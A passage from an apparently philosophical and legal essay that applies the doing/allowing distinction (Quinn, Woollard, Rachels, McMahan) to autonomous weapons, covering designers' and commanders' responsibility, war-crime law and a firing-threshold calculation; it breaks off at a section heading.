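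His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, is about who has authority over a person's body. Suppose the operator may kill the farmer whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose. If she spares him, it is then only because their gain would not outweigh his loss. He has no say in the matter, and his body seems to "belong to the human community" instead of to him.

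Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not identified anything special about rights against being harmed. A society could also give people some say over their bodies by making rights over the upper half stronger than rights over the lower half. That rule would be arbitrary, but Quinn's argument does not seem to exclude it.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to close this gap. In her main examples, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives straight to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car but drives on, and Victor dies. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, so Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, although in both versions he saves himself and Victor dies.

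Woollard explains the difference by asking whether a fact about Bob's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the death or only a background condition. Bob pushes, the boulder rolls and the boulder hits Victor, so the push belongs to the sequence. When Bob drives on, the absence of his car is only a background condition, like the absence of a wall. From this she builds an argument about belonging:

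1. A thing belongs to a person only if she has special authority over what happens to it.
2. She therefore needs protection against other people's behaviour damaging it, which Woollard calls causal imposition.
3. She also needs protection against having to use it for other people whenever they need it, which Woollard calls normative imposition.
4. A constraint against doing harm gives the first protection, and a permission to allow harm gives the second.
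5. Without a distinction between doing and allowing, then, nothing would really belong to anyone, not even a person's own body.

Neither protection is absolute. Woollard accepts that a driver may have to take a heart attack victim to hospital even if this badly damages the car. But she holds that authority over one's body means little if it disappears whenever something important is at stake. A critic could reply that people's bodies belong to them only in some weaker sense that doesn't depend on the distinction between killing and letting die. On that view, though, it is unclear what objection the farmer could make to someone who kills him to save two strangers.

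### Two cousins and a bathtub

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but he finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. The cases are meant to be identical except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Jones hardly seems any better. Rachels concluded that when a killing is worse, it must be because of something else, such as the motive.

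In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels applies the same view to famine. He maintains that letting people die by not giving to relief efforts is just as bad as killing them. Foot had already considered the comparison. She thought there was "something wrong with us" for allowing people to starve, but that equating this with sending them poisoned food would be nonsense.

The bathtub case has a military version. Two commanders each want a village's land. One bombs the village. The other is about to bomb it when he notices fighters on their way to massacre everyone there, so he orders his drone to let them pass. It would be odd to think much better of the second commander than of the first.

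Defenders of the distinction usually accept this kind of judgement but deny that it proves the general claim. Rachels's inference works only if a factor that matters in some cases makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, pointed out that this assumes moral factors are added together. If one factor multiplies another, it can matter a great deal in most cases and make no difference when the other is zero.

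Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify harming someone, not how bad an unjustified harm is. Suppose that killing someone takes ten units of justification and letting someone die takes two. Smith and Jones, the murderous cousins, have no justification at all, so both are in the wrong and may be equally wicked. Someone with five units may let a person die but may not kill. The operator who must choose between the farmer's family and the village has a serious reason for either choice, so the cousins' case is a poor guide to what she should do.

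Some philosophers deny that Smith and Jones are morally equal. Scott Hill notes that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds the boy drowning and decides to kill him anyway, and thinks this man is worse than either of the others. Kamm suggests asking what it would be permissible to do to each man to bring the boy back. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

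Persson and Savulescu have a harder case for defenders of the distinction, because it involves good motives and concerns justification directly. A machine supplies a dying patient with a drug to which his body has adapted. If the doctors switch it off at a certain moment, he will die of shock. If they leave it on, he will fall into a final coma at that same moment. Switching it off would kill him, but Persson and Savulescu think it unreasonable to forbid this when he loses nothing by it, so killing is not always harder to justify than letting die. This refutes the claim that the difference matters in every pair of cases. It is less damaging to Quinn and Woollard, who explain the difference by a person's need for protection against harm he does not want. Their explanation still applies to the farmer, who, unlike the patient, has his whole life to lose.

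### Trouble drawing the line

Bennett accepted that there is a real distinction between doing and allowing, but he thought it had no moral importance of its own. Roughly, he held that a person's contribution to an outcome is positive if only a minority of the things she could have done would have produced it, and negative otherwise. Someone who pours salt on a slug contributes positively to its death, since almost anything else she did would have left it alive, while failing to move it out of the path of a car is a negative contribution.

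The number of alternatives does not seem to matter morally, as Bennett argued. He suggested that killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. He saw no moral difference between killing and letting die when avoiding a killing is as difficult as preventing a death and everything else is equal.

Bennett's account gives strange results in some cases. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Most things the first assassin could have done would still have ended in the victim's death, so on Bennett's account his contribution appears to be negative, although he fired the fatal bullet. Bennett replied that the relevant outcome is the victim's death at that particular time. Howard-Snyder answered by changing the case so that the second assassin's bullet would have killed the victim at exactly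 the same time.

Kagan's broader challenge is to find a line between killing and letting die that matches people's judgements about cases and also matters morally. A natural test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a new king who refuses to feed his penniless younger brother. If the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king only lets him starve.

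Perhaps the test should be whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been absent. Howard-Snyder's counterexample is a Gestapo torturer who kills a prisoner. If he had stayed at home, a colleague would have done the same thing at the same time, but the torturer still killed the prisoner. Finally, one could ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. This removes the distinction, because people who let someone drown could also have prevented the death by behaving differently.

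There is also some doubt about the intuitions behind all these examples. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of respondents preferred a plan that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same expected result. When the researchers described the same plan as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Some critics conclude that people dislike losses more than missed gains and mistake this for a difference between doing and allowing. Kamm answers with the case of a driver rushing five healthy people to get antivenom before a plague of snakes arrives. He still may not run over someone blocking the road, although all six stand to lose the lives they have.

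### Three ways to leave a village undefended

These disagreements have practical consequences for weapons. In each of the following cases, nobody innocent is near the truck, and the operator's conduct allows it to reach the village:

- She never launches her missile.
- She launches it, then steers it into an empty field before it reaches the truck.
- She switches off an automatic gun that another unit has set up to protect the village.

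In all three, the fighters do the killing. Woollard notes that people do not normally say someone has done or allowed a harm that came about wholly through another person's independent will. To isolate the operator's contribution, suppose the truck has no driver and is rolling towards the village loaded with explosives.

| Account | Never launching | Steering her own missile away | Switching off another unit's gun |
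|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Quinn | Allows | Does | Does |
| Bennett | Allows | Does, if the missile would otherwise stay on course | Does |
| McMahan | Allows | Allows | Does |
| Woollard | Allows | Allows | Does |

All five agree that an operator who never launches the missile does nothing to stop a dangerous sequence that is already under way.

Steering the missile away is an act, so Quinn would treat it as doing harm. Bennett's verdict depends on the guidance system. If the missile flies itself, almost anything else the operator does will leave it on target, so her contribution is positive. If it needs constant steering and most movements of her hand would send it astray, her contribution is negative. This detail doesn't seem to make any moral difference, which is more or less what Bennett thought.

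Jeff McMahan's work on withdrawing aid gives a more plausible explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his test, a person who removes a protective barrier merely allows the harm if she provided the barrier herself and it either still needs something from her or has not yet taken effect. In one of his examples, an accountant misunderstands his client and is about to sign away 10% of her income to save people in a poor village. When she telephones to stop him, she performs an act, but she only withholds her own aid. The operator also provided the missile, and it has not yet stopped the truck, so steering it away is more like never launching it than like attacking the village.

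The automatic gun is different because somebody else provided it. McMahan imagines a firefighter who sets up a net beneath a person jumping from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch five other people, he lets the jumper die. The operator who switches off another unit's gun resembles the enemy, at least if she has no authority over the gun.

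McMahan also allows for people who act on each other's behalf. If both units belong to the same army, and their commander orders the gun off so that it can protect a larger town, the army may be redirecting its own aid. A hacker outside the army who sends the same command is removing protection that isn't his to withdraw.

Woollard reaches similar results by asking who the barrier belongs to. In her examples, a car shields Victor from a boulder, and Bob drives it away. Bob merely allows harm if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's. The missile belongs to the operator's side, so its absence is only a background condition. If the gun belongs to the villagers, switching it off clearly does them harm. If it belongs to another unit, switching it off still seems to count as doing harm on her account, since the Stanford Encyclopedia's version also covers harmful effects on a third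 party's belongings.

Foot's classification looks least convincing here. She regarded removing an obstacle as "enabling", a kind of allowing, which puts sabotaging the gun in the same category as leaving a missile on its rail. Samuel Rickless defends that result and suggests that cases like the enemy and the net mislead people because the enemy is malicious. But Foot also thought that allowing harm can sometimes breach a negative duty. If someone deliberately let a beggar starve to use his body for research, she thought people would probably see such a breach, and she could say the same of the saboteur. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead make enabling a third category, harder to justify than allowing harm but easier than doing it.

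Persson and Savulescu object to the whole approach. On their definition, a person lets something happen only if it would also have happened had she made no decision. If the operator had fainted after launching the missile, it would have hit the truck, so on this definition she causes the villagers' deaths by steering it away. They suspect that McMahan calls such withdrawals letting die because he already thinks them permissible, since resources that "properly belong" to someone are ones she may rightfully use. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues give this suspicion some support because they found that people's moral views affect whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing.

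Yet classifying an act as killing or letting die is not the same as judging whether it is permissible. On McMahan's test, an operator who steers her own missile away out of spite merely lets the villagers die, but she acts very badly. Ownership is a moral notion, but we can know whose missile it is without knowing whether she may divert it. Woollard accepts that the distinction depends on what belongs to whom and thinks it should, because the distinction is about intruding on other people.

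Doing nothing can also be much closer to killing when the missile is already in flight. Suppose the operator has launched it at the truck and then discovers that the passengers are a family. If she does not steer it away, her latest contribution is an omission, but she can hardly say that she merely let them die. Quinn discussed a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn held that the passenger kills, because the train acts as his agent. Whether an autonomous weapon can be an operator's agent in the same way depends on whose choice its conduct reflects.

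Even if the operator had launched by mistake, her own earlier act would give her a special reason to intervene. Jason Hanna describes someone who has poisoned a teapot and must choose between warning the one person who will drink from it and saving five strangers from drowning. He thinks she must warn her potential victim, although normally she should save the five. By the same reasoning, the operator should turn her missile away from the family before she rescues a larger number of people from a danger she did not create.

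### When letting die is still wrong

Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, killing is harder to justify than letting die. The doctrine does not settle whether a particular case of letting die is justified. Foot notes that a man who lets his child starve can be as guilty of murder, in law and in morality, as one who uses poison.

Under Woollard's argument, an operator also has a much weaker permission to withhold help than Bob has. Bob may refuse to stop the boulder because stopping it would kill him. An operator in a distant control room risks neither her body nor her possessions. The missile belongs to a state that bought it to use in war, and she may have a duty to protect the village. The farmer's claim not to be killed remains just as strong, because it depends on his body belonging to him and not on what the operator would lose.

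The doctrine supports a rule that stops the drone from killing the farmer's family, even if more villagers die as a result. It does not support a rule that stops the drone from attacking four known fighters on an empty road, where the shot would not kill anyone innocent. The ethical governor held fire in that situation only because nobody had written an obligation that covered a single truck.

Even the farmer's protection may have a limit. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) aimed partly to defend the distinction but suggested that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than we would like. He asks whether, when someone must either kill one person or let two die, how she acts on that one occasion can really matter more than a whole extra life. On the road to the village, the difference is 16 lives. Quinn would answer that the doctrine protects the farmer's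 authority over his own life, not the operator's moral purity. This explains why a difference of 16 lives might not justify killing the farmer, but not how large a difference would. If the fighters were about to kill 20,000 people, few defenders of the doctrine would insist that the operator hold fire.

In a reply to Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe asked who has a right to complain when someone is left to die. She thought a doctor could give all of a scarce drug to the one patient who needed it all without wronging the five others, since none of them was owed it. But if the doctor gave it to nobody, all six could reproach him. Suppose two trucks are heading for two villages and the drone has only one missile. On Anscombe's view, the operator may save the smaller village without wronging anyone in the larger one. But if she brings the missile home unused for no good reason, she wrongs the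 people of both.

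## Whose act and whose omission it is when a machine decides

In the cases so far, a person controlled the missile. When jamming cuts the radio link, software determines whether the drone fires, and it is harder to say who kills the people in the truck or who lets the villagers die. The candidates are the drone itself, the engineers who designed it, the commander who sent it and, if the link still works, an operator who is watching and could intervene.

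### Whether a weapon can be a moral agent

A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly and deserve blame. On most accounts, this requires the ability to recognise moral reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Some philosophers add that a moral agent must be able to care about doing the right thing. Young children have these abilities only in part, which is why adults don't hold them fully responsible.

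Present weapons do not appear to have any of them. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia could recognise a few kinds of object and steer towards one. An ethical governor compares a certainty value with a threshold. The threshold may reflect a careful judgement about how bad it is to kill a civilian, but that judgement belongs to the people who set the threshold. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots cannot act for the right reasons because they lack abilities such as moral imagination, and that giving them tasks that call for moral judgement is therefore morally problematic.

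If the drone is not a moral agent, it cannot wrong anyone. But a family killed by a drone has not simply had bad luck, as it would if lightning had struck the truck. People built the drone, chose its rules and sent it to that road, so they may bear at least some of the responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, credits Andreas Matthias with first pointing out in 2004 that it is hard to hold people responsible for machines that learn. Because such machines adapt to their surroundings, they will make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users could have predicted. When such a mistake causes harm, there is a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame anyone.

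Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can control what it does. The commander accepted some risk but did not order this attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He also thought a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he considered using such weapons unethical.

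A common reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, even if he could not predict the particular attack. He was reckless if he knew that the drone might well kill civilians and launched it without good reason, and negligent if he didn't know but should have. A family may still die even though everyone took reasonable care, but this can also happen with artillery shells.

This reply seems right for weapons whose error rates people can estimate before launch. It is weaker if nobody can estimate them, although launching the weapon might then be reckless. Compensation is less of a problem than punishment, because a government can owe money to a victim's relatives even if nobody is to blame.

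Even a real gap in responsibility would have to be weighed against the lives at stake. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and a court could punish someone for every death, whereas autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 50 and leave nobody to punish. It would be perverse to prefer 50 more deaths so that someone could be tried for them, since wrongful killings deserve punishment largely because the victims' lives matter.

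### Whether the robot is the killer

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, puts less weight on responsibility. He concedes that his earlier argument is controversial and suspects that it requires a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have. He turns instead to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons. On Nagel's view, an attacker can kill an enemy soldier and still respect his humanity, provided the attacker is responding to him as a person and to what makes him a legitimate target.

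If the drone itself kills the four fighters, this relationship is missing, because the drone has no attitude towards them. Sparrow thinks this explains much of the unease about killer robots. But he points out that the strongest form of the objection depends on treating the robot as the killer. If the drone is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the fighters and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away doesn't know whom he will kill either, and neither does a soldier who lays a landmine.

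The villagers could make a similar complaint if the drone holds fire. If letting software determine whether the fighters die is disrespectful to them, letting it determine whether anyone rescues the villagers may be disrespectful too. And if it is the officer who kills when his tool fires, he is also the natural person to ask when it doesn't.

Sparrow still supports a ban on autonomous weapons. He argues that respect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses, and that most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person "like vermin". This version of the objection works even if the officer is the killer. However, it depends on attitudes that could change, and Sparrow acknowledges that what counts as respect varies over time.

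### The argument about designers

The engineers decide long before the drone meets the truck how it will respond to fighters, families and people with their hands up. This suggests an argument that the distinction between killing and letting die does not apply to them:

1. Designers choose in advance what the weapon does in every case.
2. That choice covers holding fire as well as firing.
3. Whoever chooses a policy does the harms it leads to.
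4. Therefore, deaths that result from holding fire are the designers' doing, just as deaths that result from firing are.

If this is right, the farmer and his three children beside the truck lose much of their protection. A designer who wrote a rule against killing bystanders would be responsible for 20 deaths in the village, and a designer who wrote a rule letting the drone fire would be responsible for four. Both would have done harm rather than allowed it, so the rule that led to fewer deaths would look better.

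The first premise is too strong. The ethical governor nearly satisfies it, because people write its rules explicitly. But even its designers may not have considered a lone truck when they defined a convoy. The designers of a learning system choose the training examples and the goal, and they may not know what the system will do with an unfamiliar truck.

Sometimes a weapon fails to fire even though nobody decided that it should hold fire. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Gaeta mentions the case as an example of a fault in a defensive weapon. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that the battery had been running for about 100 hours, during which a small timing error had grown until the radar was searching in the wrong place. The army had already written corrected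 software, which arrived the day after the attack. The designers had not chosen to let Scuds through, so if anyone was at fault, it was for failing to find the error, correct it sooner or tell crews clearly to restart the system.

A defender of the argument could limit it to cases that designers foresee. The second premise is then hard to dispute, since a rule for when the drone fires also determines when it holds fire. The argument depends mostly on the third premise.

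### The unwatched beach

Suppose a town has two beaches but only enough lifeguards for one. In April, the council draws up a roster that leaves the north beach unwatched all summer, and in July a swimmer drowns there. Although the council chose this policy in advance, put it in writing and knew that someone might drown, it allowed the death rather than causing it. If the council instead had a policy of opening a sluice every Tuesday, and the water flooded the beach and drowned a swimmer, it would have caused the death, because its policy was to do something that kills people.

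The third premise is therefore false as it stands. People can adopt a policy of doing harm, allowing it, or both. Drawing up the roster is an act, and so is telling a lifeguard to stay at home, but neither drowns the swimmer. Likewise, an engineer acts when writing the rule "hold fire if a child is near the target", but the fighters still do the killing in the village.

The roster may still be wrong. If the council could have hired a second lifeguard cheaply, the swimmer's family has a serious complaint, and the council cannot say in its defence that it had to decide in seconds. Designers also have time to consult others, run tests and compare rules. Because they can plan ahead, a bad policy is harder to excuse, whether it does harm or allows it.

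The council's position would be worse still if it had put up a sign on the north beach saying that a lifeguard was on duty, because swimmers would have relied on protection that did not exist. Something similar could happen if an army withdrew its soldiers from the village because it expected the drone to stop any attack, although the drone's designers knew that it would hold fire whenever a farmer was near the target. Those who arranged this would have replaced one protection with a weaker one. If the soldiers belonged to another force, or if the villagers had given up their own weapons, this could come close to doing harm.

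### Governments and driverless cars

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, made a parallel claim about governments in a 2005 article on the death penalty. They argued that if each execution deterred several murders, a government that refused to execute murderers could not excuse itself by saying that it had only let other people kill. A government always chooses between sets of policies, so they thought that the distinction between acts and omissions had little or no force for it. (Some studies at the time claimed a large deterrent effect, but a National Research Council panel concluded in 2012 that such research did not show whether the death penalty raises or lowers the murder rate.)

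The beach case is a problem for this claim too, since the council is a government and still only allows the swimmer to drown. Sunstein and Vermeule have a stronger argument if they mean that governments have unusually strong duties to protect people, which makes "we only let it happen" a poor excuse. But as Foot observed, even a very strict duty to help does not automatically permit killing.

A better argument that designers should count lives does not need the third premise. Suppose 2,000 people live near the road, and before the war each of them is equally likely to end up beside the truck or among the people whom the fighters would kill. Each person's chance of dying is 1% if the drone holds fire (20 ÷ 2,000) and 0.2% if it fires (4 ÷ 2,000). Everyone therefore has a reason to want a drone that fires, even though firing kills innocent people.

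This argument has some force when risks are equal and the people concerned have a say. But farmers who live along the road are more likely to be near a truck than people in the village, and the army is unlikely to have asked any of them. The farmer's hypothetical consent to a rule is also weaker than actual consent, and he would need to have given up much of his authority over his own life, which is what the distinction protects on Quinn's and Woollard's accounts.

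Driverless cars raise a similar issue. In the usual example, a crash is unavoidable, and the car can either continue into five pedestrians or swerve into one. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that such cases differ from human trolley cases in ways that affect how the distinction between doing and allowing applies and how much it matters. In Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she argues that the distinction still matters morally but requires care, because a self-driving car is very different from a human agent.

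One such difficulty is that the car is the danger to all six pedestrians. Whoever is responsible for putting it on the road will harm someone whichever way it turns, much like the driver of Foot's runaway tram. The villagers are threatened only by the fighters, not by the drone. A rule that a car should hit as few people as possible therefore does not imply that a drone should kill bystanders whenever this would save a larger number.

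The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics does not make this distinction. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A robot above the road would break this law whether it fired beside the farmer's family or held fire.

Some philosophers raise the possibility that if killing is worse than letting die because of what it shows about the killer, and the drone is not an agent, then a killing by the drone may not be especially wrong. An army could then avoid a moral prohibition by giving the job to a machine. One proposal is to treat "autonomising" a harm as a third category beside doing and allowing. A simpler answer is that the prohibition rests on the farmer's claim not to be killed, which is equally strong whether a person or a drone is about to kill him. The people who send the drone have to respect that claim.

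### Weapons that can only call off an attack

A weapon with minimal constraints isolates the issue, because its constraints can stop an attack but never start one. If they fail to detect a hospital, the missile hits it, as it would have without them. The only new errors they introduce are missed engagements.

Suppose an army fires 1,000 missiles with such constraints. Five turn away from people whom planners had mistaken for fighters, saving four people each time. Two turn away from fighters hiding under a false red cross, and each time the fighters go on to kill 20 villagers. The constraints have saved 20 people but led to 40 deaths. If killing is no worse than letting die, the army should probably remove or improve the constraints. But if each killing counts as much as five deaths that the army allows, the 20 killings it avoided outweigh the 40 deaths it failed to prevent (100 against 40).

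These figures are invented, and defenders of the distinction need not think that it sets a fixed ratio for weighing one kind of death against the other. The example shows only that the moral defence of the design can depend on the distinction. If the constraints prevent more deaths than they allow, the design can be defended without it. Either way, the design has a legal advantage, because the law of war does not oblige the army to attack the fighters.

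The defence also depends on ownership. Diverting a missile in flight through a built-in constraint is much like the case of the operator who steers her own missile into a field. McMahan and Woollard count that as allowing harm, while Quinn counts it as doing harm. Anyone who defends such weapons by distinguishing doing from allowing therefore has a reason to prefer McMahan's or Woollard's version. Even on their accounts, a supplier who secretly added the constraint would be in a different position, because he would be removing protection that was not his to withdraw.

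### The human act in a war crime

Criminal lawyers divide most offences into an external part, the *actus reus*, and a mental part, the *mens rea*. If the drone kills a family, the first step is to find the act. Gaeta rejects the idea that it could be the drone's own movement. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy would count any movement of a machine's arm as an act, whether or not anyone willed it. The traditional theory requires a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that reflects a person's will. A third theory counts conduct that has a social impact, but its supporters can reply that machines do not yet have enough social standing to act in this sense.

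Gaeta argues that the user acts. The relevant war crimes consist in "directing", "making" or "launching" an attack, and a person who attacks with a drone does this even if software selects the target. The target's civilian status is a separate circumstance. If a fault sends the drone towards a family, the user has still launched the attack, just as a gunner has when a defective shell lands on a house.

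She compares this with the conviction of a driver whose Tesla ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 while on Autopilot and hit another car, killing two people. He was supposed to be supervising the Tesla. The comparison helps show that automation does not remove a person's responsibility, but it fits an operator with a working radio link better than a commander who has lost contact.

Finding the act does not prove the crime. Courts must also decide what the commander intended or knew, and the main treaties differ:

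| | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|
| Must the attack kill or seriously injure someone? | Yes | No, for the crime of directing an attack at civilians |
| Is recklessness about hitting civilians enough? | Yes, on the usual reading | Generally no, on the court's present reading |
| Can a failure to act count as launching an unlawful attack? | It provides a basis for this | Disputed |

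A commander who believed the drone would strike only fighters may therefore have carried out the external part of the crime without the required state of mind, so Gaeta's argument narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it.

Designers are harder to prosecute. Gaeta notes that they usually work in peacetime, without a link to a particular armed conflict, and a war crime requires such a link. She mentions that a state's duty to review new weapons could be turned into a duty on the individuals involved, but does not explore the idea.

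It is harder for the state to avoid responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The scholar Bérénice Boutin objects that an autonomous weapon's link to human conduct may be too weak for the usual rule, and would treat the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control. Gaeta considers this unnecessary, since soldiers carry out the attack whatever weapon they use. On either view, a state may owe the family's relatives compensation even if no individual is guilty. Lawyers still disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rules on targeting at all.

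### Failing to stop the drone

Suppose the operator can see that the drone is about to hit a family but does nothing. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks whether the operator's failure to stop it is a war crime. Article 57 requires people to suspend an attack in such cases, but breaking that rule is not itself a war crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the omission amounted to carrying out an unlawful attack.

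Most national legal systems, in some form, treat a failure to act as committing the crime if the person had a legal duty to act and was able to do so. This doctrine is called commission by omission. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I supports the same approach by requiring states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no such general clause because its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

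Asser Institute (2023), the Dutch research centre where Bo works, illustrates the doctrine with someone who could easily save a drowning person but chooses not to. The example leaves out the duty to act, which is much of what makes the doctrine plausible. In many legal systems, a lifeguard on shift has a duty to rescue a swimmer, but a stranger on the beach does not. Bo argues that the operator resembles the lifeguard, since the duty to suspend an unlawful attack applies to the people who execute it. She admits that monitoring a drone is arguably different from executing an attack.

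The other condition is the ability to intervene. An operator with a clear picture, a stop button and ten seconds can intervene, but one who is watching 50 drones and has half a second may be able to do so only in theory. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo therefore proposes a new treaty obligation to ensure human control over these weapons, arguing that without such control, unlawful attacks would go unpunished.

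If liability depended only on the ability to stop a drone, an army could protect its operators from liability by giving them no way to stop one. The Russian operators who launched drones at Zaporizhzhia had no radio link to them, so none of the operators could have been guilty of failing to stop one. But Gaeta's approach still applies to the launch, and a court could ask what the operator knew then about the drone's likely targets. Bo's treaty obligation would matter most where the operator didn't know enough to be guilty.

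The operator's state of mind is a further obstacle. If she wants the family dead, or is virtually certain that they will die, the mental requirement is met. She may instead notice civilians near the target, dismiss the risk and let the drone continue. Bo expects many failures to be reckless or negligent in this way, because the weapons are fast and hard to understand. Recklessness could be enough under Additional Protocol I, but prosecution at the International Criminal Court would be more difficult. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, her reply to Heller, Bo (2025) nevertheless disputes that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability.

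There is no corresponding crime of failing to make the drone fire. If its constraint blocks a lawful shot at the fighters and the operator declines to override it, she has not launched an unlawful attack by act or omission. She may have neglected a moral or military duty to the villagers, but the doctrine Bo discusses does not make this a war crime.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also liable for crimes by subordinates under his effective control if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers have proposed treating an autonomous weapon as one of these subordinates. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander can withdraw the weapon, restrict its area and change its orders, much as he can with soldiers.

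Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can do such things with any weapon, and nobody thinks a rifle is a subordinate. Effective control is a relationship between people, and it includes the ability to discipline subordinates or refer them for prosecution. A commander can do neither to the drone, even though he can switch it off or reprogram it.

Spadaro also objects that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, which a drone cannot commit because it cannot have the necessary intent or knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias think the external part of the crime is enough, by analogy with a soldier who has an excuse. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never meet the mental requirement. The same problem can arise with a human operator. If she honestly did not know that the drone would kill a family, she may have committed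 no crime, and her commander is then not liable for failing to prevent one.

That protection weakens after the first mistake. Suppose the drone kills a family because its software confuses farm tools with rifles, and the commander reads a report about it. If he sends out more drones with the same software, he can no longer claim surprise. Spadaro argues that the commander would be responsible for failing to prevent war crimes that he knows, or should know, an operator will commit with the state of mind the crime requires. He may have to ground the drones until someone corrects the fault. Before any such incident, he should train operators to understand the drone's limits and to shut it down, and he should restrict where and when they use it.

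In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) call on courts to adapt command responsibility to systems that recommend targets, such as Lavender. One of Spadaro's objections does not apply to these systems, because an officer who approves a target is a human subordinate. A prosecutor might still struggle to prove that the officer knew the recommendation was wrong.

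The commander whose drone lets the four fighters pass is not liable under command responsibility. His omission allows a massacre, but the killers are not his subordinates. If the fighters belong to an organised group, their own commander may be liable for the deaths in the village, provided he knew what they were planning and could have stopped them.

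## How certain a weapon must be before it fires

Before an autonomous drone takes off, someone has to set its firing threshold, which is how probable it must be that a target is lawful before the drone may fire. A higher threshold spares more civilians but lets through more fighters who may go on to kill, so whoever sets it takes a position on how to weigh killing people against letting them die, perhaps without noticing.

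### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the truck carries fighters. If it doesn't, firing kills m civilians. If it does, holding fire lets n villagers die. Let k be how many times worse it is to kill a civilian than to let one die.

If the drone fires, the expected moral cost is (1 − p)km, measured in deaths allowed. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pn. Firing is better when pn > (1 − p)km, which rearranges to:

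p > km ÷ (km + n)

In the truck example, m is 4 and n is 20. If killing is no worse than letting die, k is 1 and the threshold is 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%. People who think killing is worse will choose a higher k.

On the road where one truck in 50 carries fighters, a truck that the classifier flags once has a 28% chance of carrying them. A second independent flag raises the chance to 88%, and a third raises it to 99%, because each flag multiplies the odds by 19 (95% ÷ 5%).

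| k | Threshold | One flag (28%) | Two flags (88%) | Three flags (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| 10 | 67% | Hold | Fire | Fire |
| 100 | 95% | Hold | Hold | Fire |

The same calculation can start from a threshold and find the k it implies. An engineer who sets the threshold at 95% because it sounds cautious has, in this case, treated killing one civilian as being as bad as letting 95 die. If the fighters threatened only four villagers, the same threshold would imply a k of 19. The ethical governor has one threshold for each class of target, so the moral weight it implies changes with the number of people in danger, which probably nobody intended.

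The formula makes three assumptions, and relaxing them changes the numbers:

- **The fighters' deaths count for nothing.** If each counted as much as a death allowed, the threshold for k = 10 would rise from 67% to 71%.
- **Firing always works.** A missile that sometimes misses doesn't change the threshold if a miss harms nobody, since it is as likely to miss a family as to miss fighters. But if a second truck means that stopping this one has only a 50% chance of saving the village, the threshold for k = 10 is 80%.
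- **There is no other option.** If someone could warn the village and save 15 of the 20 people, only five lives would depend on the shot, and the threshold for k = 10 would be 89%.

If the fighters are driving home to sleep and threaten nobody, n is zero and the formula never permits firing. The law does permit firing in this case, so an army would want n to include military advantage as well as lives, which makes n much harder to estimate.

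### When several sensors are wrong together

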